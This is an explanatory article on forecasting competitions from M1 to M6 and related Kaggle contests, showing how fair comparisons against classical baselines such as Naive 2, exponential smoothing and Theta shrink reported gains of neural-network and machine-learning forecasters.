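# What forecasting competitions reveal about inflated claims of deep learning progress

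## What forecasting competitions are and how they score a forecast

In a forecasting competition, organisers publish the earlier part of many series of measurements, keep the most recent part secret and ask entrants to predict it. The best known are the M competitions, named after the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis, who held the first in 1981 and published its results in 1982. He invited its seven participants by telephone or post. The fifth, M5, ran in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, and drew 8,229 participants from 101 countries, according to *The future of forecasting competitions* (Makridakis, Fry and colleagues, 2021).

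Forecasting competitions have become a check on the hundreds of papers that propose new forecasting algorithms, many of them neural networks, and report better accuracy than older methods. Researchers usually choose the data, the rival methods and the error measure for their own papers, but they choose almost none of these in a competition.

### Series, horizons and held-back data

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order. Suppose a shop's sales in six successive years are 100, 112, 109, 118, 121 and 125, and a forecaster knows only the first four. Years 5 and 6 are the test data, the observations withheld from a method in order to score it. The forecast origin is the date the forecast starts from, here year 4, the last year the forecaster knows. The horizon is the number of steps ahead the forecast reaches, here two.

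In the simplest design, the organisers score every method from one start date. With a rolling start date, they score a forecast, reveal more data, ask for a new forecast and average the errors over all rounds. Svetunkov (2025) explains in *Rolling Origin* that this helps because an outlier or a sudden shift in level can make a poor model look better than a good one in a single test.

For the shop's sales, which of two rules is more accurate depends on the year the forecast is made. One rule repeats the last value, and the other, called drift, adds the average past yearly change to it. From year 2, drift forecasts 124 for year 3 and misses by 15, while repetition misses by 3. From year 5, drift forecasts 126.25 for year 6 and misses by 1.25, while repetition misses by 4.

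Rolling contests are harder to run, though, because entrants have to come back for every round and more of them drop out. The test data of one round also become training data for the next, which can lead to leakage (information about the test data reaching a model before scoring). Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, think that a single start date may be enough in contests such as M3 and M4, because their series cover different periods and one odd year cannot distort them all.

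### The methods

The usual minimum benchmark is Naive 2. It estimates how far each month or quarter usually stands above or below the trend, removes that seasonal pattern, repeats the last adjusted value for every period being forecast, and puts the pattern back. The shop's yearly figures have no seasonal pattern, so Naive 2 forecasts 118 for both missing years.

Exponential smoothing takes a weighted average of all past values, with smaller weights on older ones. MathWorld's *Exponential Smoothing* gives the update rule as $l_t = \alpha x_t + (1-\alpha)\, l_{t-1}$, where $x_t$ is the newest observation, $l_t$ is the smoothed level and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and a starting level of 100, the shop's first four years give levels of 100, 106, 107.5 and 112.75, and the last is the forecast. These forecasts lag behind a rising series, so other versions add a trend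 (Holt's method) or a trend that flattens out over the horizon (damped smoothing).

ARIMA, short for autoregressive integrated moving average, predicts the next value from a weighted sum of recent values and recent forecast errors. It usually works on the changes between successive values instead of the values themselves. Theta was first described in a complicated way, but the statistician Rob Hyndman explains in *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions* that it amounts to the average of a straight trend line and an exponential-smoothing forecast with drift.

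A neural network is a flexible formula with many weights, which a computer adjusts until the outputs match known examples. The older way to forecast with one was to train a separate network on each series. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018), in *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, did this for 1,045 monthly series, using the latest one to five values to predict the next. The longest series had 126 observations, and they held back the last 18. No network therefore had more than 108 points to learn from, which is very little for a method whose main strength is flexibility.

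Cross-learning gets around the shortage of data in any one series by training a single model on many series at once. The model still forecasts each series from that series' own past, but its weights are fitted to all of them, so a network with millions of weights becomes workable if there are enough related series.

An ensemble combines the forecasts of several models, often by taking their plain average. Comb, a standard benchmark, is the mean of simple, Holt and damped exponential smoothing. When one model overshoots and another undershoots, their errors partly cancel.

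Much of the literature sorts these methods into "statistical" and "machine learning". In *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods* (2022, dating from 2019), Januschowski, Gasthaus and colleagues argue that this division is "probably of a tribal nature". In practice, "statistical" has meant variants of exponential smoothing and ARIMA, while "machine learning" has meant either everything else or just neural networks and random forests (averages of many decision trees). The labels don't reliably match the properties people attach to them either. For instance, damped exponential smoothing is non-linear, and some machine-learning methods are linear. They prefer to classify methods by criteria such as whether a method estimates its parameters from one series or from all of them, and how much structure its designer assumes in advance.

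These researchers worked at Amazon, and some had built neural forecasters there, so they were not neutral about how networks did in such comparisons. But the objection seems right. If each network in a test learned from one short series, a loss for machine learning doesn't show how a network would do after training on thousands of series. The labels are still hard to avoid because people use them when they claim progress. Here, "classical methods" means simple forecasters such as exponential smoothing, ARIMA and Theta, and "machine learning" means neural networks and tree-based methods. Neither term indicates whether a method uses cross-learning.

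### Three error measures

An average miss of 15 units is excellent for a product that sells 2,000 a month and terrible for one that sells 30. Organisers who want to average over thousands of series therefore need a measure without units. Write $Y_t$ for the actual value, $F_t$ for the forecast, $n$ for the number of known observations and $h$ for the horizon. The symmetric mean absolute percentage error divides each miss by the average size of the actual value and the forecast:

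$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{2}{h}\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+h}\frac{|Y_t-F_t|}{|Y_t|+|F_t|}\times 100\%$$

Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, recommended against every measure that the first and third M competitions had used, on the ground that they can become infinite or undefined on ordinary data. In their place they proposed the mean absolute scaled error. It divides the average miss by the average change from one observation to the next in the known data, which is the error that plain repetition of the last value would have made there. A later version, given here, uses the change from one season to the same season a cycle later, where $m$ is the length of the cycle (12 for monthly data, 1 for yearly). For yearly data the two versions are the same:

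$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{h}\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+h}|Y_t-F_t|}{\frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{n}|Y_t-Y_{t-m}|}$$

M4, the 2018 competition, used sMAPE and this seasonal version of MASE. Its overall weighted average compares a method with Naive 2 on each measure and takes the mean of the two ratios:

$$\text{OWA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{sMAPE}}{\text{sMAPE}_{\text{Naive 2}}}+\frac{\text{MASE}}{\text{MASE}_{\text{Naive 2}}}\right)$$

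In the shop example, a forecaster in year 4 predicts sales for years 5 and 6. Naive 2 gives 118 for both years. Sales rose by 18 over three yearly steps, so drift adds 6 a year and gives 124 and 130. Actual sales were 121 and 125, so Naive 2 misses by 3 and 7, and drift by 3 and 5.

For Naive 2, the two terms of sMAPE are 6/239 (2.51%) and 14/243 (5.76%), which average 4.14%. For drift, they are 6/245 (2.45%) and 10/255 (3.92%), which average 3.19%. MASE divides each method's mean absolute error by the average size of the yearly changes in the known data. Those changes were 12, 3 and 9 in size, an average of 8, so the mean absolute errors of 5 for Naive 2 and 4 for drift give MASEs of 0.625 and 0.5.

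| | Naive 2 | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts for years 5 and 6 | 118, 118 | 124, 130 |
| sMAPE | 4.14% | 3.19% |
| MASE | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| OWA | 1 | 0.785 |

The OWA of drift is the mean of 3.19/4.14 = 0.770 and 0.5/0.625 = 0.8, which is 0.785, or about 21% less error than Naive 2. To score many series, M4's organisers first averaged sMAPE and MASE over all of them, then divided each average by the Naive 2 average.

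sMAPE has an odd property that is visible in year 5. Both forecasts miss by 3, yet the one that is too low costs 2.51% and the one that is too high costs 2.45%, so "symmetric" is a generous name. Worse, whenever the actual value is zero, any forecast other than zero scores 200%, however close it was. The textbook chapter *Error measures* covers both problems and adds two warnings about MASE. Forecasters often compute the denominator from the test data instead of the known data, which gives a usable number but a different one from everybody else's. And a MASE above 1 does not mean that a method is worse than naive forecasting, since the numerator may cover forecasts many steps ahead while the denominator covers one. In a tourism study that the chapter cites, competitive methods scored 1.38 on monthly data and 2.28 on yearly data.

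### How a competition differs from a comparison in a paper

In 1979 Makridakis and Michèle Hibon compared forecasting methods on 111 series, and the simple methods did well against ARIMA. According to Hyndman's history, the result was badly received at the Royal Statistical Society. The statistician Chris Chatfield suspected that it reflected the skill of the analysts, who he thought were more comfortable with simple procedures than with the elaborate routine for fitting ARIMA models. Makridakis and Hibon responded with the first M competition, a new study of 1,001 series in which other people submitted the forecasts.

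Chatfield's complaint applies to nearly every paper that introduces a method. The authors know their own method much better than its rivals, and they see the test data while they work. Hewamalage and colleagues describe papers in which the authors trained only the new method to minimise absolute error, trained its rivals to minimise squared error, and then scored every method on absolute error. This favours the new method, though nobody need have cheated.

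In a competition, each entrant tunes their own method, and the organisers hold the test data. M4 took entries from 1 January to 31 May 2018, and the organisers released the test data on 4 July, according to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page. They also published the rank of every entry, including those that did badly, whereas researchers writing a paper can quietly drop a dataset on which their method failed.

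Organisers also choose the measure before anyone knows who it favours. M4's rules named OWA for point forecasts. Outsiders could comment on other parts of the design before the contest opened, and in R-bloggers' *M4 Forecasting Competition update* (2017), Hyndman thanked Makridakis for acting on his concerns. Armstrong's *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (2001) advised anyone testing a method to fix the criteria in advance and to compare the method with reasonable alternatives. Authors can do both without a competition, but many don't, and outsiders often cannot check. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos began their 2018 study after reading a paper with strikingly accurate stock-market forecasts. They wrote to one author, then to the journal's editor, then to another author, and never got the information they needed to reproduce the results.

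A reported gain is the published improvement of a new method over a baseline, the existing method it is compared with. The surviving gain is the part that remains after a fair comparison. Suppose a network's published error is 10% lower than that of exponential smoothing, but only 3% lower once someone tunes the smoothing method properly. The reported gain is 10% and the surviving gain is 3%. A surviving gain can also be zero or negative.

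### What a competition cannot settle

A competition's ranking of methods may not hold for other data. M5 used sales from ten American stores, and Makridakis, Fry and colleagues warn that its findings need not apply to a grocer in China, or even to another American grocer a few years later. M4 was far broader, with 100,000 series from several domains, but some business forecasters objected that it had too few weekly, daily and hourly series and no outside information such as promotions. Castle, Doornik and Hendry, who entered M4, attribute the difficulty of economic forecasting largely to the many sources of nonstationarity, meaning change over time in how a series behaves (*Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, 2019). If they are right, the method that ranks first in one period need not rank first in the next.

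A competition ranking doesn't show why a method did well. The winner of M4 combined exponential smoothing with a neural network, and the final table could not show how much each part contributed. Januschowski and colleagues suggested removing one part at a time and scoring what is left. This kind of controlled test is better suited to a paper than to a competition. A ranking also depends on the team's skill, so a good idea can finish low if the team carries it out poorly.

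A more accurate forecast is not always more useful. If two forecasts lead a factory to the same production plan, the factory gains nothing from the extra accuracy.

This protection also ends once organisers release the test data. Later researchers can then try version after version against the known answers, so a better score is weaker evidence than it was during the contest. Anyone has been able to download M4's answers since July 2018, so a method that beats the winner's OWA in a later paper has not passed the same test. New competitions with fresh data reduce this problem, as Hyndman has argued.

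## What the M competitions found from 1982 to 2024

In the first three M competitions, complicated methods had no dependable advantage over simple ones. They did have an advantage in M4 and M5, but no deep neural network (one with many layers) won either competition on its own. M6 covered financial markets, where most teams did worse than a forecast that treated every outcome as equally likely.

### M1 to M3

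Simple methods had outperformed ARIMA even before M1. In Makridakis and Hibon's 1979 comparison, Naive 2 was on average 1.4% more accurate than ARIMA, and simple exponential smoothing was 2.61% more accurate (Makridakis and Petropoulos, 2020, *The M4 competition*).

M1 repeated the exercise on 1,001 series. Its organisers concluded that complex methods do not necessarily forecast better than simple ones. According to the University of Nicosia's *M1 competition* page, they also found that an average of several methods tended to beat the individual methods in it, and that the ranking of methods changed with the error measure and the horizon. Because rankings change in this way, an author who tries enough measures and horizons will often find a combination on which a new method leads.

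M2, published in 1993, responded to another complaint about M1, that business forecasters usually know something about the product or the state of the economy, whereas M1's entrants had little beyond the numbers. M2 had only 29 series, but it ran in real time with human forecasters. The organisers sent out data, collected forecasts, then sent updated data and collected forecasts again. In a third round they added an analysis of the forecasts so far, so that people could learn from their mistakes. The findings were still similar to M1's, but they are weaker evidence against human judgement than they seem, because the data were proprietary and the organisers disguised them with multipliers. Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023), in *The M6 forecasting competition*, doubt that the participants had a fair chance to use what they knew.

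M3, published in 2000, used 3,003 series, and its organisers made a point of inviting neural-network researchers, according to the University of Nicosia's *M3 competition* page. One automatic neural network took part. The table gives the average sMAPE over all horizons for seven of the methods, from the 2018 study by Makridakis and colleagues, and adds how far each method's error was below Naive 2's.

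| Method | sMAPE | Error below Naive 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Theta | 13.0 | 16% |
| Damped smoothing | 13.6 | 12% |
| ARIMA (Box-Jenkins) | 14.0 | 10% |
| Automatic neural network | 14.1 | 9% |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 14.4 | 7% |
| Holt's method | 14.6 | 6% |
| Naive 2 | 15.5 | – |

The network beat three standard benchmarks, with gains of 9% over Naive 2, 2% over simple smoothing and 3% over Holt's method. A paper that compared it only with those benchmarks could have reported these gains accurately, but Theta's error was 8% lower than the network's.

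Eleven years later, Crone, Hibon and Nikolopoulos (2011), in *Advances in forecasting with neural networks?*, reported on a competition that gave neural networks a fair test. It used 111 monthly series from M3, with a smaller set of 11, and drew 59 submissions. The final comparison on the full set covered 22 neural and related methods and 11 statistical ones. None of the 22 beat Theta, which had an sMAPE of 14.89. The best network scored 15.18 and was the only one to beat damped smoothing, which scored 15.90. A new and complex statistical method came first, so complexity did help here, though not in the neural methods.

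Crone and colleagues were fairly positive about this, with some reason. Four networks beat the automatic network from M3, so the field had improved on its own earlier work. Ensembles of neural and related methods did better than combinations of statistical ones. An echo state network, a type of neural network, beat every other method on short seasonal series, which are supposed to be the worst case for flexible methods. But a researcher who compared new networks only with older ones would have seen a decade of steady gains, even though Theta, a method from 2000, was still ahead. The rankings also depended on the error measure. The best network came third on sMAPE and eleventh on MASE, while Theta came second on sMAPE and first on MASE.

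### M4

By the time the organisers announced M4, forecasters had used the M3 series so often that Hyndman, in *M4 Forecasting Competition*, described them as "done to death". M4 had 100,000 new series, about 33 times as many as M3. The organisers also asked for prediction intervals, ranges meant to contain the actual value 95% of the time. According to the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions*, 248 individuals and teams took part, and 50 of them submitted forecasts for all 100,000 series.

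The main benchmark for M4's 100,000 series was Comb, an average of three textbook methods that anyone can compute in a few lines of code. Makridakis and Petropoulos count sixteen entries that beat it. SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020) puts the number of competitors at 49, so 33 of them, about two thirds, did no better than Comb.

*The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018) reports that the six pure machine-learning entries did worst of all. None beat Comb, and only one beat Naive 2.

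Slawek Smyl, a data scientist at Uber, came first with a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network, and its sMAPE was 9.4% lower than Comb's. A team from the University of A Coruña in Spain and Monash University in Australia came second. They averaged seven statistical methods and one machine-learning method, using a machine-learning algorithm to choose the weights. Both entries' 95% prediction intervals were about the right width, whereas earlier methods had nearly always made them too narrow. Of the 17 most accurate methods, 12 were combinations of mostly statistical forecasts. The top two entries contradicted the organisers' prediction that complex methods would not beat simple ones.

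Makridakis and Petropoulos call the years between 1979 and M4 a "forecasting winter" and M4 the start of spring. They report that Smyl's hybrid method beat Naive 2 by 19.3%, but that figure divides the gap between their final sMAPEs (11.37 and 13.56) by the hybrid's own error. Divided by Naive 2's error, which is the usual way to state a gain, the improvement is 16%. Theta also beat Naive 2 by 16% in M3, eighteen years earlier and with a far simpler method, though the two competitions used different series, so the match may be a coincidence. The hybrid's 9.4% margin over Comb in M4 is better evidence of progress, since both methods forecast the same series.

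### How the winning hybrid works

Smyl (2020), in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, begins with the difficulty of training one network on thousands of series that have different seasonal patterns and values ranging from the tens to the millions. The usual remedy is to rescale every series to run from 0 to 1. This hides how strongly a series grows, because a rise from 100 to 110 and a rise from 100 to 200 look almost the same after rescaling. Future values may also fall outside that range.

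Smyl uses exponential smoothing to do the rescaling. For a series with one seasonal cycle, the method tracks a level $l_t$ and a seasonal factor $s_t$:

$$l_t=\alpha\,\frac{y_t}{s_t}+(1-\alpha)\,l_{t-1},\qquad s_{t+K}=\beta\,\frac{y_t}{l_t}+(1-\beta)\,s_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the observed value and $K$ is the number of periods in a cycle, which is 12 for monthly data. A seasonal factor of 1.2 means that the month usually runs 20% above the level. Each series has its own $\alpha$, $\beta$ and starting seasonal factors. Smyl dropped the trend term that Holt's method would include and used the network to model the trend instead.

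Next, the program takes a window of recent values, divides each by the latest level and by its seasonal factor, and takes logarithms. This puts all series on a similar scale, with values near zero. The shop from the earlier example has yearly data, so it has no seasonal factors. With $\alpha = 0.5$, its level in year 4 was 112.75. A window of the last two years, 109 and 118, becomes $\ln(109/112.75) = -0.034$ and $\ln(118/112.75) = 0.046$. The network also receives a code for the field the series comes from, such as finance or demographics.

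The network is a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries information forward as it steps through a series. Cross-learning comes from using the same network weights for a whole group of series. The network outputs all the forecasts at once, for instance 18 numbers for a monthly series. The program then reverses the scaling by taking the exponential of each output and multiplying it by the level and the right seasonal factor. If the network gave 0.08 and 0.13 for the shop, the forecasts would be $112.75 \times e^{0.08} = 122.1$ and $112.75 \times e^{0.13} = 128.4$.

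Smyl's program adjusts the smoothing coefficients of every series and the shared network weights together to reduce forecast error, whereas an ordinary two-stage method first removes the seasons and then trains a network on what is left. The levels and seasonal factors change slightly after each pass through the data, so the program rescales everything again. Smyl regards this as one of the most important reasons for the method's success. A standard seasonal adjustment is likely to be least reliable at the end of a series, where the forecast begins.

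Working in logarithms made the forecasts slightly too high, so Smyl trained the network with a penalty a little larger for forecasting too high than for forecasting too low. The final forecast is an average over several training runs and the last few passes of each.

The hybrid is therefore poor evidence that neural networks had overtaken classical methods by 2018, because exponential smoothing handles each series' level and seasonality and the network only has to learn what remains. The hybrid is good evidence for cross-learning, since the network could not have learned much from any one of these series. Smyl also reports that plainer LSTMs did slightly worse in his own trials and that networks without a memory would have done worse still, so the choice of network mattered.

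### What had already happened on Kaggle

By the time academics were discussing M4, data scientists on Kaggle had been forecasting real company data for several years. Bojer and Meldgaard (2020), in *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions*, reviewed six such contests from 2014 to 2018. Before M5 had finished, they suggested that these results might foreshadow it.

| Competition | Series | Winner's error below the better naive forecast | What the winner used |
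|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart store sales (2014) | 3,331 | 27% | Statistical methods, including exponential smoothing |
| Walmart stormy weather (2015) | 255 | 30% | Regression |
| Rossmann (2015) | 1,115 | 74% | Boosted trees |
| Wikipedia traffic (2017) | about 145,000 | 27% | Neural networks |
| Corporación Favorita (2018) | about 210,000 | 60% | Boosted trees and neural networks |
| Recruit restaurants (2018) | 821 | 27% | Boosted trees and neural networks |

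Gradient boosting builds many small decision trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. It took over from statistical methods in the Rossmann contest. Neural networks became prominent in the Wikipedia contest, where they took six of the top eight places.

The percentages in the table need careful reading because they are relative only to forecasts that repeat the last value or the last season's value. Bojer and Meldgaard sensibly chose these benchmarks because exponential smoothing and Theta cannot handle the gaps in the Kaggle data without extra steps. But these benchmarks are very easy to beat for retail sales, which jump with every promotion. In the Rossmann contest, the winner's error was 74% below that of the naive forecast, 31% below that of a simple benchmark (the median sales for each store, weekday, year and promotion status), and 11% below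 that of an entry that combined ARIMA and exponential smoothing with boosted trees.

In other contests, simple entries came even closer to the winners. In the 2014 Walmart contest, one entrant aligned the holidays across years, took a weighted average of the two nearest weeks of the previous year, adjusted for growth, and finished third, 4% behind the winner. In the Wikipedia contest, an entry that used Kalman filters (a classical statistical technique) and medians finished eighth, about 6% behind the winner.

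### M5 and the reversal

M5, in 2020, brought the M competitions to Kaggle. Teams had to forecast daily unit sales of 3,049 Walmart products in ten American stores, 28 days ahead. They also received prices, holidays and other events, and the days on which stores accepted food-assistance benefits. The organisers scored totals as well, by product, department, store, state and so on, which made 42,840 series. The accuracy half of the contest attracted 5,507 teams. (The other half asked for estimates of uncertainty.)

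*The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) compared the teams with 24 benchmarks. The strongest benchmark was exponential smoothing, fitted automatically to each product in each store, with the forecasts added up to get the totals. The table shows the share of teams that beat this benchmark and each of two naive forecasts. The last column shows what the shares would have been if every team had picked the best of its submitted forecasts.

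| Benchmark | Teams that beat it | If each team had picked its best submission |
|---|---|---|
| Naive (repeat the last value) | 48.4% | 63.7% |
| Seasonal naive | 35.8% | 48.8% |
| Exponential smoothing | 7.5% | 12.2% |

Although 2,666 teams beat the naive forecast, only 415 beat exponential smoothing. So 84% of the teams that could have claimed an improvement over the naive forecast did not improve on a standard smoothing method.

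The last column matters just as much to readers of papers. A researcher who works with public test data can see which forecast scores best, which no team could do before the test data came out. In M5, picking each team's best submission in hindsight would have raised the number of teams that beat exponential smoothing from 415 to 672, a 62% increase, without improving any forecast.

But the winner, an undergraduate in South Korea named YeonJun Im, had an error 22.4% lower than exponential smoothing. Five teams had errors more than 20% lower, and 42 had errors more than 15% lower. In earlier M competitions, the winning margin was never over 10%.

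Im used LightGBM, a software library for gradient-boosted trees. He trained 220 models on different slices of the data, such as one store or one department within a store, and forecast each series with the unweighted average of six of them. Four of the top five teams relied on LightGBM. The runner-up adjusted its LightGBM forecasts to match the overall trend predicted by N-BEATS, a deep neural network. The third-place entry averaged 43 deep LSTM networks, used no trees, and beat exponential smoothing by 20.2%. Deep learning was therefore competitive in M5, but trees that took much less computation to train were slightly better.

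Machine learning went from last place in M4 to first in M5, two years later. Cross-learning is the most likely explanation. The M4 series came from unrelated sources with no dates attached, so a model could learn only loose regularities from them. The M5 series came from one company over the same days, so a model that learned how Christmas or a price cut affects one product could apply this to thousands of others. Classical methods that fit one series at a time cannot do that. M5 entrants also had price and event data, which the exponential-smoothing benchmark did not use, so part of the 22.4% comes from the extra information rather than the algorithm.

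Most of the gain also came from a small number of series. The organisers gave equal weight to twelve levels of aggregation, from the sales of one product in one store up to Walmart's total across all ten stores. The nine upper levels contain only 154 series but made up three quarters of the score. On the other 42,686 series, which track sales of individual products, the top 50 teams were on average only about 3% better than exponential smoothing, compared with 40% on Walmart's total. When the organisers ranked the methods on each series separately and averaged the ranks, exponential smoothing finished ahead of nine of the top 50 teams, including the runner-up.

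The organisers had good reason to weight series by dollar sales, since retailers care most about the series with the highest sales. But a shop manager who orders stock for single products would have gained much less from M5's best methods than the headline improvement.

### M6

M6 was a live contest in which teams forecast outcomes that had not yet happened. The organisers chose 50 American stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds. Every four weeks, for twelve rounds from March 2022, teams estimated the probability that each asset's return would fall in the lowest fifth of the 100, the next fifth, and so on. They also submitted a portfolio.

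The score, called the ranked probability score, is zero for a perfect forecast and penalizes confident mistakes. A team that gave an asset a 100% chance of finishing in the top fifth scored 0.8 if the asset finished in the bottom fifth. The benchmark gave every asset a 20% chance of finishing in each fifth, which requires no knowledge of finance and scores 0.16 on average.

Of the 163 teams that took part from the start, 38 (23.3%) beat this benchmark. Excluding teams that submitted the benchmark as their forecast, the share was 38 of 138 (27.5%). Of all 163 teams, 47 (28.8%) built portfolios that beat equal investment in all 100 assets. Only 11 (6.7%) beat both benchmarks, and none of the 11 improved on the benchmark forecast by more than 2.2%.

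Overconfidence was a large part of the problem, even among the 38 successful teams. Makridakis and colleagues found that when these teams gave an event a probability above about 30%, it happened less often than they had forecast. Forecasting and investment scores were also almost uncorrelated across teams, with a correlation of 0.04.

M6 shows how little forecasters can gain on prediction problems with almost no signal, such as stock prices. In a live test with a $300,000 prize fund, the best teams of 2022 improved only slightly on equal probabilities. A paper that reports large gains on stock prices therefore warrants a lot of suspicion. M6 provides little evidence on how neural networks compare with classical methods.

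Many teams also stopped updating their forecasts, a known weakness of rolling contests. Only 26 of the 163 teams submitted new forecasts in all twelve rounds, and 39 submitted just once. The organisers carried old forecasts forward, so many of those scored in the last round were more than six months old. This neglect may explain some of the poor results. All five winners of the forecasting prize updated every round, but across all teams the number of submissions had little connection with the score.

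Whether a seventh M competition had reported by December 2026 is unconfirmed, so the record stops at M6.

### Objections and replies

Supporters of deep learning can fairly say that M4 never tested it. Only eight of the 49 competitors used any machine learning, and because teams chose whether to enter, the six weak entries may reflect who took part more than how good the methods are. The organisers reply that anyone could enter and that there was a €27,000 prize. This doesn't fully answer the objection, since a good research team may have had other priorities.

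M5 gives the objection more support. It had many more entrants than M4, and deep networks came within about two percentage points of the winner. Later papers also report neural networks with better scores than Smyl's on the M4 data, though the test data was public by then. M4 is evidence against the many papers that had claimed better forecasts from machine learning by 2018, since most of the pure machine learning methods entered in it lost to Naive 2, but it doesn't show that machine learning cannot forecast.

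Another worry is that the competition data do not resemble the data people need to forecast. Brundage (2019), of Google, wrote in *The M4 Forecasting Competition* that M4 was a huge success but differed from the forecasting problems he and his colleagues had worked on. M4's organisers had excluded intermittent series, which have many periods with zero sales. Bojer and Meldgaard found that in four of the six Kaggle contests, more than 98% of the series were intermittent to some degree. The Kaggle series were also mostly more random than M4's, and many had weaker trends.

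The organisers accepted the complaints about M4's mix of series and its lack of outside information and designed M5 to address them, but M5 covers only one retailer. Neither competition justifies a claim about forecasting in general, though a rough rule fits both. Combinations of classical methods are very hard to beat on short monthly, quarterly or yearly series with no other information, while machine learning models trained across many series are clearly better on large sets of related daily series with prices and calendars.

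In *Fathoming empirical forecasting competitions' winners*, Alroomi, Karamatzanis and colleagues (2022) raise a third problem, that every M competition has had a different winner. They note that M5 was the first clear win for pure machine learning and that this arguably will not happen again. Their co-author Konstantinos Nikolopoulos had competed in M3 with the Theta method, so he had some stake in the older results.

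Researchers asked 73 experts why the winners of the M competitions had changed, received 17 replies, and interviewed seven experts. The most common explanation was the dataset. Most of the experts who answered did not think machine learning's success in M5 was a coincidence. The sample is small, and its members mostly know each other's work, so the results show what forecasters believe and not much more.

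The results are more stable than the list of winners makes them look. Averaging several forecasts helped in M1, and most of the top methods in M4 and all of the top three in M5 used it. Cross-learning methods won M4, M5 and several of the Kaggle contests. One of the interviewed experts pointed out that the method that came fourth in M4 finished 47th in M5, but that still put it in the top 1% of 5,507 teams.

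## Choosing a baseline that a new method must beat

A reported gain depends on both the new method and the baseline, and the person reporting it usually chooses both. In the 2018 study by Makridakis and colleagues, the best neural network had an average sMAPE of 12.09 on forecasts up to 18 months ahead. Naive 2 scored 12.77, so a paper could truthfully have reported that the network cut the error by 5.3%. But Theta scored 10.89 on the same series, so the network's error was 11% higher than Theta's.

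Anyone checking a gain should therefore look hard at the baseline. Four rules prevent most of the trouble:

1. Include Naive 2 and the best classical method, properly tuned. Naive 2 shows whether the new method has learned anything at all, and the classical method shows whether it adds to what forecasters already have.
2. Compare ensembles with ensembles. Averaging many models improves almost any method, so a single model is a weak opponent for an average of fifty.
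3. Give the baseline the same data. M5's machine-learning entries could use prices and holidays, while the exponential-smoothing benchmark could not.
4. Fit the baseline to the same objective. If the test covers 18 months, a method fitted to predict only the next month starts at a disadvantage.

### What a naive forecast reveals

The stock-market paper that prompted the 2018 study appeared in the journal *Neural Networks* in June 2017. Makridakis and colleagues tried and failed to replicate its results. Its forecasts looked far too accurate to them because share prices are close to a random walk, a series whose next change cannot be predicted from its past.

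Suppose a share costs about 100 and moves by about 1 on a typical day. The naive forecast, which repeats yesterday's price, has an error of about 1%, and on a chart it sits almost on top of the real price, a day late. A network with a 1% error would look accurate but might have learned only to copy the last price. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that complex models usually end up following such a series as the naive forecast does, and often improve on it by only a small percentage. On data with clear seasons, a new method should at least be compared with a forecast that repeats the value from the same season a year earlier.

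According to Makridakis and colleagues, most published studies of machine-learning forecasts had claimed satisfactory accuracy without comparing them with simple methods. In a large and careful 2010 study, Ahmed and colleagues tested eight machine-learning methods on 1,045 monthly series from M3, forecasting one month ahead, but compared them only with one another. Their best method, a multilayer perceptron (a basic neural network), had an sMAPE of 8.34, 47% lower than the worst method's 15.79. When Makridakis and colleagues ran the simple method Naive 2 on the same series, its sMAPE was 8.59, which was better than six of the eight methods and practically tied with a seventh.

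### Eight classical methods against ten machine-learning methods

The 2018 study kept those 1,045 series and added the missing comparisons. The eight classical methods were Naive 2, simple exponential smoothing, Holt's method, damped smoothing, Comb, Theta, and automatic versions of ARIMA and exponential smoothing, which choose a suitable model for each series. The ten machine-learning methods were Ahmed and colleagues' eight plus two recurrent networks, one of them an LSTM.

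The team first tried ten ways of preparing the data on the multilayer perceptron and compared its errors on the held-back months. On raw data the network had an sMAPE of 9.15, which is worse than Naive 2. After a power transformation and the removal of seasonal patterns, its sMAPE was 7.96. Choosing the preparation by looking at the test data is normally a fault, but here it could only have helped the networks, so their defeat is more convincing. The team settled on an option that was slightly better on MASE, with an sMAPE of 8.39, but even 7.96 would have been worse than every classical method except Naive 2.

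On one-month forecasts, all ten machine-learning methods had a higher error (sMAPE) than every classical method except Naive 2, and eight of them also did worse than Naive 2, which scored 8.58 after the power transformation. The LSTM came last with 11.67. It had fitted the known data more closely than ARIMA, with a fitting error of 1.84 against 2.59, but its forecasts were 62% worse. This is overfitting, in which a flexible model treats random noise as a pattern.

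The study tested only the two best networks at 18 months, so it doesn't show how the other eight machine-learning methods would have done at long range. The team tried three ways of forecasting 18 months ahead: one network that forecast a single month and then used its own forecasts as inputs for later months, one network that produced all 18 forecasts at once, and 18 separate networks that each forecast one month. The first and simplest worked best. With the multilayer perceptron, the 18 separate networks took about 4,000 times as long to run as a naive forecast and were still less accurate.

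The best-performing network was a Bayesian neural network, which uses prior assumptions to constrain its weights. The table compares it with five classical methods.

| Baseline | Baseline's sMAPE | Network (12.09) compared with it | Baseline's MASE | Network (0.93) compared with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive 2 | 12.77 | 5.3% better | 1.05 | 11.4% better |
| Holt's method | 11.51 | 5.0% worse | 0.94 | 1.1% better |
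| ARIMA | 11.28 | 7.2% worse | 0.89 | 4.5% worse |
| Simple smoothing | 11.26 | 7.4% worse | 0.97 | 4.1% better |
| Theta | 10.89 | 11.0% worse | 0.90 | 3.3% worse |

The same forecasts can be 11.4% better than one baseline and 11% worse than another. On MASE, the network beats Naive 2 and two standard forms of exponential smoothing, and a paper with only those three baselines would look fairly thorough. The comparison with ARIMA shows the network's weakness most clearly. ARIMA is roughly a multilayer perceptron without the non-linear parts, so a network that forecasts less accurately than ARIMA has gained nothing from its extra flexibility.

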